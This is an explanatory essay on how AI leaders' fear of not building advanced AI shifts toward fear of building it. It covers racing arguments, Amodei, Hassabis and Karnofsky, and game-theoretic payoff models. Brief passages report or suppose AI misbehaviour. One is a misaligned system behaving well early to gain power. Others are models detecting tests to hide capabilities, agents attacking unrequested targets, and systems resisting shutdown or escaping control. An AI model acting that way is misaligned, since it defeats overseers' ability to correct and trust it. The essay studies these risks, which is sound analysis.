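# How fear of not building advanced AI turns into fear of building it

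## Two fears about advanced AI, and what counts as a shift between them

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the stronger ones that companies and governments hope to build next. Among people who expect such systems to change the world, two fears conflict. The fear of not building is that holding back would leave advanced AI to a worse builder or forgo its benefits. The fear of building is that making advanced AI is dangerous, whoever makes it. Some people entered the field because of the first fear and later came to act on the second.

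Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that failing to build AI deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. A person can hold both fears for years without contradiction, which makes it hard to tell when one has become stronger than the other.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task; Fortune (2026) defined it more strongly, as AI smarter than all humans combined. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with roughly human ability across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, so the models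 that count as frontier change as the technology improves. When Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed rules for frontier models in July 2026, he wanted regular updates to the benchmarks used to decide which models qualify, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development. A pause is a temporary stop to training or development.

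### The fear of not building

The fear of not building advanced AI takes three forms, and each depends on different facts. The first is the fear that a hostile rival will win. Amodei still held this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first. President Donald Trump put it more bluntly when he rejected the call to slow down, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," as Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

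In the second form, the rival may be careless rather than hostile. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, explained this worry in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He argued that too many companies and people in AI do not believe in the risks or do not care about them, and that they would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal because it would improve their chances of winning and make recruiting easier. If everyone who shares his view of the danger stayed away from AI companies, he expected that progress would slow slightly but thought the result would be worse on balance.

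The third form is the fear that the world will lose the benefits of AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he gives a personal reason for urgency, which is that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This fear doesn't depend on rivals. A treaty that bound every builder equally would reassure someone who fears only rivals, but it would worsen this fear because more people would die before cures arrived.

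### The fear of building

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as damage to labour markets. They class loss of control as a malfunction. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, though Bengio and colleagues use a slightly wider definition that includes cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts their definition and adds that even permanent loss of control need not end in extinction, because people might survive in a marginal position.

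Such a state would come about through misalignment. An AI system acquires objectives its developers did not intend and grows capable enough to pursue them, and people stand in the way. Karnofsky pointed out in the 2025 interview that the best early strategy for such a system might be to do nothing wrong. People would find it helpful, put it in charge of more and more, and make it more powerful themselves. Anyone worried about alignment would then have almost no bad behaviour to point to as evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe a related difficulty that already exists. Models distinguish test settings from real use more often than before, so dangerous capabilities could escape detection before release.

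The second main form is misuse, in which the system does what its user wants, and the user wants to attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Fear of misuse counts as a fear of building because a malicious user can still get access to a careful developer's model.

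The third form is the fear of concentrated power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no chapter on it, but *A personal letter on transformative AI* (Rosenfeld, 2026) lists the extreme centralisation of political and economic power alongside biological weapons and loss of control. This fear looks much like the fear of a hostile rival. But people who fear a rival want someone more trustworthy to hold the power, whereas people who fear concentrated power doubt that anyone can be trusted with it.

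The two fears also overlap in the second form of the fear of not building, which is a worry about careless builders. A person with this worry already accepts that AI can go badly wrong by accident, and differs from someone who fears building it only in believing that a careful builder would avoid the accident.

### The competition frame and the caution frame

The best-known comparison of the two outlooks is Holden Karnofsky's *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021). It is about AI that could automate scientific and technological progress, which Karnofsky expected to set off an explosion of further inventions. People who take the competition frame think it matters most which government, company or leaders develop such AI first, while people who take the caution frame think it matters most how, and how fast, someone develops it.

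The caution frame rests on a ranking of outcomes. Karnofsky ranked misaligned AI as the worst. The second worst was a world in which several powers already have the technology and race to outgrow one another, perhaps until they go to war or one person rules permanently. A negotiated settlement between countries would be better, and the best outcome would be enough coordination to put off irreversible steps while people work out what future they want. If this ranking is right, haste is harmful whoever wins, because it makes the two worst outcomes more likely.

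The frames lead to opposite actions. Someone in the competition frame may push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or try to speed up a laboratory whose leaders seem wise. Someone in the caution frame may discourage governments and investors from funding AI research at all, and urge laboratories to think hard before publishing or scaling up their work. People in the competition frame also often favour adversarial foreign relations, while people in the caution frame want trust between the major powers. The two groups would therefore disagree about whether a grant that speeds up a well-run laboratory does good or harm.

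Karnofsky expected people to be drawn to the competition frame by default, for reasons he did not think were good. People are more excited by helping good people beat bad ones than by preventing an impersonal disaster that sloppy design might cause, and they are overconfident about who the good ones are. Speeding up a favoured company or country is also lucrative and exciting, which caution seldom is. The dangers at the centre of the caution frame are abstract, and misaligned AI in particular sounds like science fiction such as *The Terminator*.

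He based this prediction on experience, not data. Most of his reasons concern what people find exciting or easy to picture, and a view can attract people for poor reasons and still be correct. Only his point about overconfidence counts directly against the judgements that the competition frame requires. Still, if he was right that the competition frame attracts people more, more of them will start from competition than from caution, and a move towards caution will need more explaining than a move the other way.

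Karnofsky put "serious weight on both" frames and was unsure which, if either, was more helpful. He also allowed for mixtures of the two. For example, a person might want to hurry now so that one country gains a long enough lead to take its time later. He thought much depended on how hard alignment is, and he found almost no agreement on that question. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5 per cent, and others put it above 95 per cent.

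The frames do not match the fears exactly. The competition frame covers fears of hostile and careless rivals, since both are about who builds advanced AI first. It leaves out the fear of losing AI's benefits, which a person may have without caring who delivers them.

### Four things that can change

When someone seems to have gone from one fear to the other, at least four different things may have happened.

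A belief about the facts may have changed. In September 2026, Amodei gave two such beliefs as his grounds, both of which other people can check. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face.

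People may also come to weigh the same facts differently. In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky imagined a developer content with a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world alongside a 10 per cent chance of building the most successful business in history. He stressed that he does not feel this way himself. Such a developer might later refuse the same odds without any new evidence or any change in their estimate of the danger. This kind of change is the hardest to observe from outside, because people usually explain a change of mind by pointing to something that happened.

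A recommendation can also change, with or without a change in fear. On a Davos panel in January 2026 (transcript published by the World Economic Forum), Amodei said he wished the world had five to ten years before human-level AI arrived. When the moderator suggested he slow down, he said he could not because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. Eight months later he wrote that the industry must slow down. He already wanted more time in January, so the new recommendation does not show a change in what he wanted.

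He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would have had no good use for the time. In his account, the models were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, and studying alignment on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he considered the models worth studying. Someone whose fear stayed constant could therefore have rejected a slowdown in 2023 and asked for one in 2026.

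Finally, a person's public statements may change while nothing else does. After Amodei's September essay, Elon Musk, who leads the developer xAI, posted "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that the reply outlined no specific policy and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its AI work. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, endorsed pacing and also promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access to OpenAI's systems, so he changed a policy as well as his words. A public statement can also come years after a person begins to doubt in private.

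A fear consists of beliefs and the weight given to them, which outsiders cannot see. Recommendations and statements are visible, but they also respond to money, law and reputation. A workable definition of the shift from one fear to the other therefore has to include both the underlying beliefs and weights and the visible behavior. The fear of not building advanced AI must once have given the person or institution a reason to build it, fund it or argue for building it. Later, a change in beliefs or in their weight must have strengthened the fear of building it enough to change what they recommend or do. A changed statement is evidence of a shift but is not enough to establish one. The shift can also be partial. Someone who moves from racing to build AI to building it at a controlled pace has shifted, though less than someone who gives up building it.

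### Hard cases

A person can fear building AI from the start and build it anyway. Amodei writes that he saw serious risks early in his career, and that he and his co-founders have grappled with both sides since they founded Anthropic. He could keep building because he thinks the danger depends on how developers make the systems and is not fixed in advance. His fear while building is therefore not evidence of a shift. His new recommendation in 2026 does count as a shift, because he says new beliefs about the danger led him to it. The shift is only partial, because in November 2026 he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he also wanted any slowdown to keep China from overtaking the United States and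 its allies.

Karnofsky also helps build AI while fearing it, but his case does not count as a shift to fear of building. He argued for caution in 2021. In 2025 he still thought AI was extremely dangerous and wanted the world to move more slowly, but he had gone to work for a frontier developer and thought the company should care a lot about winning. If his practical choices changed at all, they moved towards building. His wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours remarked that this financial stake makes it impossible for others to see him as independent.

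A person who goes straight from unconcern to fear does not count either, however dramatic the change. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI who began to warn of its dangers in 2023, come close to this pattern. Such people begin to take a danger seriously without having to give up an opposing fear. A researcher who always expected AI to do good is a borderline case. That expectation is a hope, and it becomes a fear of not building only if the researcher also thinks that delay does harm and has let that belief guide a decision.

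The most difficult case is the person who would stop only if rivals did, and Hassabis is the clearest example. At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked him whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He replied, "I think so." Robert Wright reported the exchange, and the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces it. The answer reflects both fears, since fear of building advanced AI makes him want restraint and fear of not building it makes him unwilling to go first. Game theorists call such a standoff a prisoner's dilemma if racing is still the better choice when the other side holds back, and a trust dilemma if it isn't.

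A conditional offer of this kind counts as a shift only if it is new. A developer who used to favour racing whatever others did, but would now stop if they did, has become more afraid of building advanced AI relative to not building it. Hassabis told the same interviewer that scientific collaboration near the threshold of AGI "was always my dream", so on that evidence he has not shifted.

The offer to stop if everyone else does may also be empty. If Karnofsky is right that many developers have no wish to slow down, they won't all stop on their own, and a person can make this promise without giving anything up. The promise means more when the person works to get the others to stop. Semafor reported that by July 2026 Hassabis was asking for an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, and for a coordinated slowdown between the frontier laboratories if major risks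 emerged. Amodei went further in September by committing Anthropic to outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, although he still tied the wider slowdown to agreement among companies and governments.

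## The argument for building it first, premise by premise

Some people who think advanced AI is dangerous have founded companies to build it. Their reasoning has five premises, and writers who want their country to win an AI race use much the same ones. In these premises, "we" can mean a company or a country.

1. Someone will build advanced AI whether or not we do.
2. A rival is close enough to build it first.
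3. The rival's success would be much worse than ours.
4. Whoever builds it will control it.
5. Our taking part does not much raise the danger.

The conclusion is that we should build advanced AI and try to be first.

If someone will build advanced AI and a rival is close, staying out leaves the lead to the rival. That matters only if the rival would do worse with it than we would, and neither of us can do anything with it unless we control it. The harm we do by joining the race must also be small compared with the harm of letting the rival win. Finally, the argument assumes that we have a real chance of winning.

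"Worse" can mean worse for the country or worse for the world. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) accordingly separates a self-interested version of the argument from a moral one. In the self-interested version, a country should race because a rival's victory would threaten its own security and prosperity. The moral version also requires that the country's victory would be much better for the world. A government can rely on the self-interested version, but founders who claim to act for humanity need the moral one.

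### OpenAI, Anthropic and Aschenbrenner

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk the idea that led to OpenAI. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from the court record of Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. Altman thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that might attract many of the 50 or so best researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn start-up-style pay if the project worked. Musk replied that evening, "Probably worth a conversation", and the founders announced OpenAI that December.

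Altman did not explain what was wrong with Google. Musk gave his own explanation in court in April 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. He said that when Google co-founder Larry Page predicted in 2015 that AI would bring utopia, he worried that Page was not taking the risks seriously. Page then called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life, and Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that remark. Musk was suing OpenAI when he testified, which gave him a reason to present its founding as an act of conscience. But his emails from 2016 and 2017 show that he distrusted Google's AI effort long before the lawsuit.

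Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Part of the case for the company is Karnofsky's claim that its withdrawal would help more careless rivals. Amodei also thinks early models were too weak for useful alignment research, which adds another reason to build powerful ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that he and Altman have also argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI first. Karnofsky and Amodei made these arguments in 2024 or later, so their statements are better evidence of how Anthropic's people defend the company than of what its founders thought in 2021.

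Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to a country in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He wrote that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, that China was still in contention, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He took misalignment seriously and treated it as a further reason to race. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), his plan was for the United States to build "a healthy lead" and use part of it for extra alignment work when AI began to improve itself rapidly. It would then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

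### Whether someone will build it anyway

The potential profit is a strong reason to expect that someone will build AGI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) points out that labour costs make up a substantial part of a world economy of about $100 trillion a year, and that AGI could replace workers one for one. A company that captured even a fraction of that sum would take in trillions of dollars. Governments have their own motive, since military leaders see AGI as possibly the greatest change in warfare since nuclear weapons.

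Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, denies that AGI is inevitable. Governments have already set limits on nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. AI also has a physical bottleneck, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips it needs. He wants governments to measure and cap the computing power used to train and run the largest systems, and to enforce the cap partly through security features in the chips.

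Such a cap might not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. For the same reason, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think countries could slow AI by threatening each other's data centres but not stop it permanently.

This reply supports only the weak premise that somebody will build advanced AI eventually, which does not imply that anyone should build it this decade. The argument for building first requires that someone will build it soon even if we work to prevent it. Altman gave no reasons for thinking so in his email.

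### Whether a rival is close

In a February 2016 email that OpenAI (2024) released, Musk told his co-founders that the probability of Google's laboratory DeepMind creating "a deep mind" rose every year. He thought it would probably pass 10 per cent within two to three years, though it might not pass 50 per cent. He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors".

The problem with that advice is that overestimating a competitor can do more than waste effort. A country that starts racing against an imagined competitor may create a real one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that its opponents will conclude that they must race too or be dominated.

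The evidence that China is racing is thin. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that developers let anyone download many frontier models. They also cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support for a Chinese race to AGI in public rhetoric or the available evidence on investment. Rendall and colleagues agreed in October 2026, adding that the United States had repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which suggests that it was not racing consistently either.

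None of this shows that China is far behind, because a Chinese company could come close to AGI through ordinary commercial competition, without any national plan to get there first. The disagreement is also partly about what "racing" means. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a country as racing only if reaching AGI before others is the main goal behind its decisions about AI. Aguirre, who uses the word more loosely, thinks that companies are already racing and that countries have partly begun. Defenders of racing can also reply that states hide their military programmes, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to China's public conduct.

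Judgements about who is close can also go out of date quickly. In December 2018 Musk told OpenAI to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". He also wrote, in an email that Tech Emails lists, that humanity's future was unfortunately "in the hands of Demis" (Demis Hassabis of DeepMind). OpenAI went on to raise far more money, and after it released ChatGPT in 2022, Google was trying to catch up.

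A rival that can steal a model does not need to be close to building its own. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's AI plans with the comment, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." He meant this as a warning about China, but since nobody can steal a model that does not exist, it is also a reason not to build first.

### Whether the rival's success would be much worse

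When the rival is a country, the worry is that it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. An authoritarian state with such an advantage could abolish free elections everywhere and make its control permanent. Losing the race would be far less frightening if the winner did not gain this kind of advantage.

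Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but it might not dominate one only slightly behind. The first country would therefore need a long lead, which is hard to keep. Catching up may be easier than pushing ahead, because a follower can train its own model on the leader's outputs.

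A follower can also steal the leader's model. People generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means withstanding a powerful state's best efforts. If theft failed, a threatened state could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which a country cannot produce with better software alone.

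Defenders of racing can answer that AI may begin to improve itself so fast that a small lead becomes an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid improvement would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. They accept that none of these points is conclusive.

They express their doubts as payoffs for two countries that must each decide whether to race. Only the order of the numbers matters.

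| Payoffs to one country | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It alone holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| According to people who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the extra risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With doubts about a decisive advantage as well | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

People who favour racing argue that each country does better by racing whatever the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy once winning alone is worth no more than joint restraint. This is true only of strict dominance, because with their final numbers a country never does worse by racing and does better if its opponent races. The slightest suspicion that the opponent will race would therefore still be reason to race. Joint restraint would be stable only if winning alone were worth less than the 3 they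 assign to joint restraint. Their case therefore depends heavily on their claim that restraint, backed by cooperation or deterrence, makes the opponent less likely to race.

The premise also depends on how well "we" would behave. Musk wrote in 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Tom's Hardware. By September 2017, two of his fellow OpenAI founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, had a similar fear about him. They told him by email that the company structure they were negotiating could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his worry that DeepMind's Hassabis could create an AI dictatorship, and they did not want a structure that would let Musk become a dictator instead.

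Countries face the same problem. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. Today's liberal democracies may be much less likely than authoritarian states to abuse a decisive advantage, but their courts and elections would have to survive a technology that gave its owner enormous powers of coercion and manipulation.

### Whether the builder will control it

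Aguirre thinks that people who want their country to race to build AGI assume that it, like other technologies, will stay under the control of the state that develops it. He gives several reasons to doubt this. Developers train a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, so they do not design its behaviour and cannot read its aims from the numbers. They can teach a system what people want without making it care, just as a psychopath can learn how decent people are supposed to behave. Almost any goal, even a benign one such as reducing pollution, also gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources and resist shutdown.

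He adds that racing makes control harder, because control requires slow, careful work. He sees only four ways for a race to end: someone stops it by agreement or force; one racer wins and prevents the others from continuing; the racers destroy each other's ability to race; or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. Reaching superintelligence first is not enough to win, since the winner must also stop everyone else. Nuclear-armed governments would foresee this and have strong reason to attack. Aguirre therefore expects that a race nobody stops will end either in a catastrophic war or with AI in charge.

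Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as a third danger of an AI race, alongside the familiar dangers of losing the race and starting a war. They expect states to demand AI that increases their own power, and they warn that this could lead to catastrophe even if the systems obey. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

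These dangers would make Aschenbrenner's plan hard to carry out. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war. It would then have to intimidate or disarm the Chinese government without causing unacceptable harm. Its leaders would also have to want to use their lead to work on safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in the current administration.

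People who expect control to succeed often hope AI can do much of the alignment research. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, but disbanded the team behind the plan in 2024. Aguirre objects that this approach is nearly circular, since people would first have to trust the system doing the research.

He claims more than his evidence supports. He calls superhuman AI inherently uncontrollable, but he also says that a completely obedient AGI is conceivable and that nobody knows how to make one. The weaker claim, that nobody knows how, is better supported, and it is enough to damage the argument for building first, which needs some reason to expect control. Rendall and colleagues quote a similarly cautious 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it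 poses none.

### Whether taking part adds to the danger

If rivals are already racing to build advanced AI, most of the danger exists whether or not one more developer joins them. A careful newcomer might reduce that danger by doing safety research that the others adopt. Anthropic's case depends on this premise more than on any other, because the company wants credit for working at the frontier without being blamed for advancing it.

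OpenAI's early emails are evidence on the other side. In February 2016 Musk wanted a "high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. In a July 2017 email, which OpenAI also published, Sutskever wrote that to be in the business of building safe AGI, OpenAI had to have the best AI results each year, expand from 600 to 5,000 training chips, and secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He estimated that one Google research group already had about 100,000 such chips. OpenAI began as an alternative to Google, and within two years it was trying to outpace Google.

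Each new founder can make the same argument. Altman wanted someone other than Google to be first, some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI. Each founder could believe one more company would do little harm, but every new company gave the others another competitor to worry about.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how speed itself makes development less safe. They borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe only while its most capable system remains below the level the developer knows how to handle. Tests can show that a system is about to exceed that level, but this is of little use if the developer won't stop for fear of falling behind. If racing also doubles the speed of progress, each generation of AI is replaced in half the time, so safety researchers have half as long to study it and use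 it in their work.

Alignment would not remove all the danger either. The winner of the race could misuse an obedient system, a frightened rival could start a preventive war, and people could gradually hand power to AI because their competitors were doing so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that societies protect themselves against such dangers with laws and agreements, which take time however quickly the technology advances.

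A developer might reply that its opponents will race no matter what it does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no opponent is certain to race and that each side influences the other, so they do not say whether racing would be right if opponents were certain to race. Their answer is stronger for a superpower than for a start-up, whose rivals may barely notice it. But a start-up's influence grows with its success, so founders who judged their effect small at first would have to reassess it later.

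### Where each doubt leads

Doubting that people can control advanced AI changes the argument the most. If nobody can control it, it hardly matters who builds it. Someone who believes this has reason to want everyone to stop, because if only one side stopped, the other could still create the same danger. Aguirre holds this view and wants governments to prevent anyone from building AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, while companies keep building powerful tools that people can control. He thinks those tools could still transform medicine and science, which would ease the fear of losing AI's benefits.

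Doubting that the rival is close changes much less. Someone who expects the winner to control advanced AI, and fears the wrong side winning, will still want to build it first but will think there is more time. A developer with a two-year lead could spend one of those years on safety and still finish ahead, which is how Aschenbrenner proposed to use an American lead. This doubt therefore supports no more than slowing down while the lead lasts.

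People may doubt that a rival's victory would be much worse than their own for either of two reasons. Some think no winner could dominate the world, so they can accept coming second. Others think any winner could, including their own side, so they want to divide the power. Sutskever and Brockman took the second view in 2017. They still wanted to build AGI, but under a structure that would prevent any one person from controlling it. For countries, the equivalent would be an international project.

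A person who no longer thinks advanced AI is inevitable has reason to try for an agreement before joining a race. The case for a ban also depends on doubting that AI can be controlled, because otherwise a halt would look possible but unnecessary. A researcher who comes to think that their own participation adds to the danger may resign, even while believing that a rival is close and that others will carry on.

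People may also doubt a premise without rejecting it. Rendall and colleagues think that control could fail, not that it must. They want the United States and China to work together on AI safety rather than halt development, and they want each country to share its solutions even if the other does not. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing makes sense because no country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. But anyone who thinks control might fail still has to decide how likely failure must be before racing becomes worse than letting the rival win.

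## When the danger of building outweighs the danger of losing

People who think advanced AI might escape control, and who also fear what a rival would do with it, have to weigh the risk of disaster against the risk of losing the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rank the outcomes of a race, which is enough to show when racing is a mistake, but not how likely a disaster must be to make it one. The model below adds the probabilities needed to work that out. Its numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of the real danger.

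### A race between two builders

Two players, which can be companies or countries, each choose whether to race or to hold back by building slowly. A player gets 1 for winning safely, v if the rival wins safely, and 0 if either of them causes a disaster, which ruins both. Someone who sets v at 1 does not care who wins, and someone who sets it at 0 thinks the rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster.

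A player who races against a rival who builds slowly is sure to win unless there is a disaster. When both make the same choice, the player wins with probability w, so the contest is worth m = w + (1 − w)v if it ends safely. The probability of disaster is c if both build slowly, e if only one races, and d if both race. Each payoff is the probability of avoiding disaster multiplied by the expected value of a contest that ends safely.

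| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The player holds back | (1 − c)m | (1 − e)v |
| The player races | 1 − e | (1 − d)m |

Suppose that an even contest is a coin toss and that a rival's victory is worth half as much as one's own. Then w and v are both 0.5, and m is 0.75. These are the payoffs to one player at three levels of danger:

| c, e, d | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Result |
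|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.7425 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.675 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.05, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.7125 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.375 | Trust dilemma |
| 0.05, 0.40, 0.70 | 0.7125 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.225 | Restraint is always better |

At the lowest level of danger, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether the rival holds back (0.95 against 0.7425) or races (0.675 against 0.475). So both race and get 0.675, although each would get 0.7425 if both held back. Each player accepts a 10 per cent chance of disaster, so people can sincerely fear what they are building and still have good reason, by their own values, to race. A promise to stop if the rival stops is worth little, because each player would gain by breaking it.

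With the middle set of numbers, racing alone has become so dangerous that a player now does better to hold back if the rival holds back. Racing is still better if the rival races. This is a trust dilemma, and it has two Nash equilibria: both players hold back or both race, and in either case neither can do better by changing course alone. With these numbers, holding back is better if the player thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that the rival will too.

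In the last row, a race between the two players is so dangerous that a player does better by letting the rival race alone (0.30) than by joining in (0.225). The danger of building now outweighs the danger of losing, even for a player who expects to lose.

As the danger rises through these three cases, the wish to exploit a rival's restraint disappears before the defensive reason to race does. With c at 5 per cent, exploiting that restraint stops being worthwhile once the risk of racing alone passes about 29 per cent. If racing alone carries a 40 per cent risk, the defensive reason disappears only when a race between the two carries a risk above 60 per cent. Someone whose fear of building grew steadily would therefore go through a period of sincerely offering to stop if everyone else did, while continuing to race. Hassabis's answer at Davos would make sense from a person in that position,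 but a player in a prisoner's dilemma can make the same offer, and outsiders cannot tell the two apart from the words alone.

The order can also reverse. Suppose a single racer is fairly safe but two are very dangerous, with c, e and d at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50. Racing alone is worth 0.90, more than the 0.7125 from joint restraint, but a player whose rival is already racing does better by holding back (0.45 against 0.375). This is a game of chicken, in which each player wants to commit to racing early enough that the other gives way.

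The defensive reason depends on how much danger the second racer adds. If d equals e, the second racer adds none. The player then compares (1 − d)m with (1 − d)v, and the chance of avoiding disaster cancels out. Racing is better at any risk short of certainty, provided that the player has some chance of winning and would rather win than lose. Even with a 99 per cent chance of disaster, racing is worth 0.0075 and holding back 0.005. However high developers estimate the danger, short of certainty, they have a reason to hold back while others race only if they believe that their own entry would add to it.

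A player can also come to prefer restraint by thinking better of the rival, without thinking AI any more dangerous. If v rises from 0.5 to 0.95 at the lowest level of danger, with risks of 1, 5 and 10 per cent, the player thinks a rival's victory would be almost as good as their own. Joint restraint is then worth about 0.965, against 0.95 for racing alone, and holding back while the rival races is worth about 0.903, against 0.878 for joining in. Restraint is now the better choice whatever the rival does.

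### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the best-known case that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's account, the case for an American race assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that these count against racing.

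Like Aguirre, they think nuclear-armed rivals would have reason to attack such a project before it was finished, because superintelligence could take away their ability to retaliate. A rival might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that the war stayed limited. The United States could avoid this danger only if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, could not see the project, or thought it was likely to win. But people who argue for racing assume that China does understand. Hiding the project would be hard, because it would need huge data centres and supply chains. And if China thought it was likely to win, the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. Better security would give China more reason to attack, because it could no longer steal the research.

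Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they think the rapid progress that produces a decisive advantage would make loss of control more likely. Loss of control would also be more serious, since the system could defeat national armies. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to seize power at home, ending the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect. Rendall and colleagues also see the risk of such a power grab.

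A country would have to get past all three dangers in turn, so moderate risks add up. If war, loss of control and the collapse of democracy each had a 20 per cent chance of ruining the project, the combined chance of ruin would be about 49 per cent. In the illustrative model with c at 5 per cent, racing alone stops being attractive at 29 per cent. Three risks of 10 per cent each would combine to 27 per cent, and racing alone would still be attractive. The argument therefore depends on the size of the risks, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They show that the assumptions behind a race raise the danger, but it could rise considerably and still leave the players in a prisoner's dilemma.

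Katzke and Futerman make a stronger point when they model states as defensive, meaning that states seek security rather than domination. In their account, if both states hold back, nobody builds superintelligence and both keep the security they already have. If a state values the present situation at 0.9 on a scale where safe victory is 1, a risk of just over 10 per cent is enough to deter it from racing alone. A state that wanted to dominate others would value the present less and accept more risk to change it. Amodei's hope that democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Katzke and Futerman quote, is at least partly a wish for something better than the present balance, even if its purpose is defensive.

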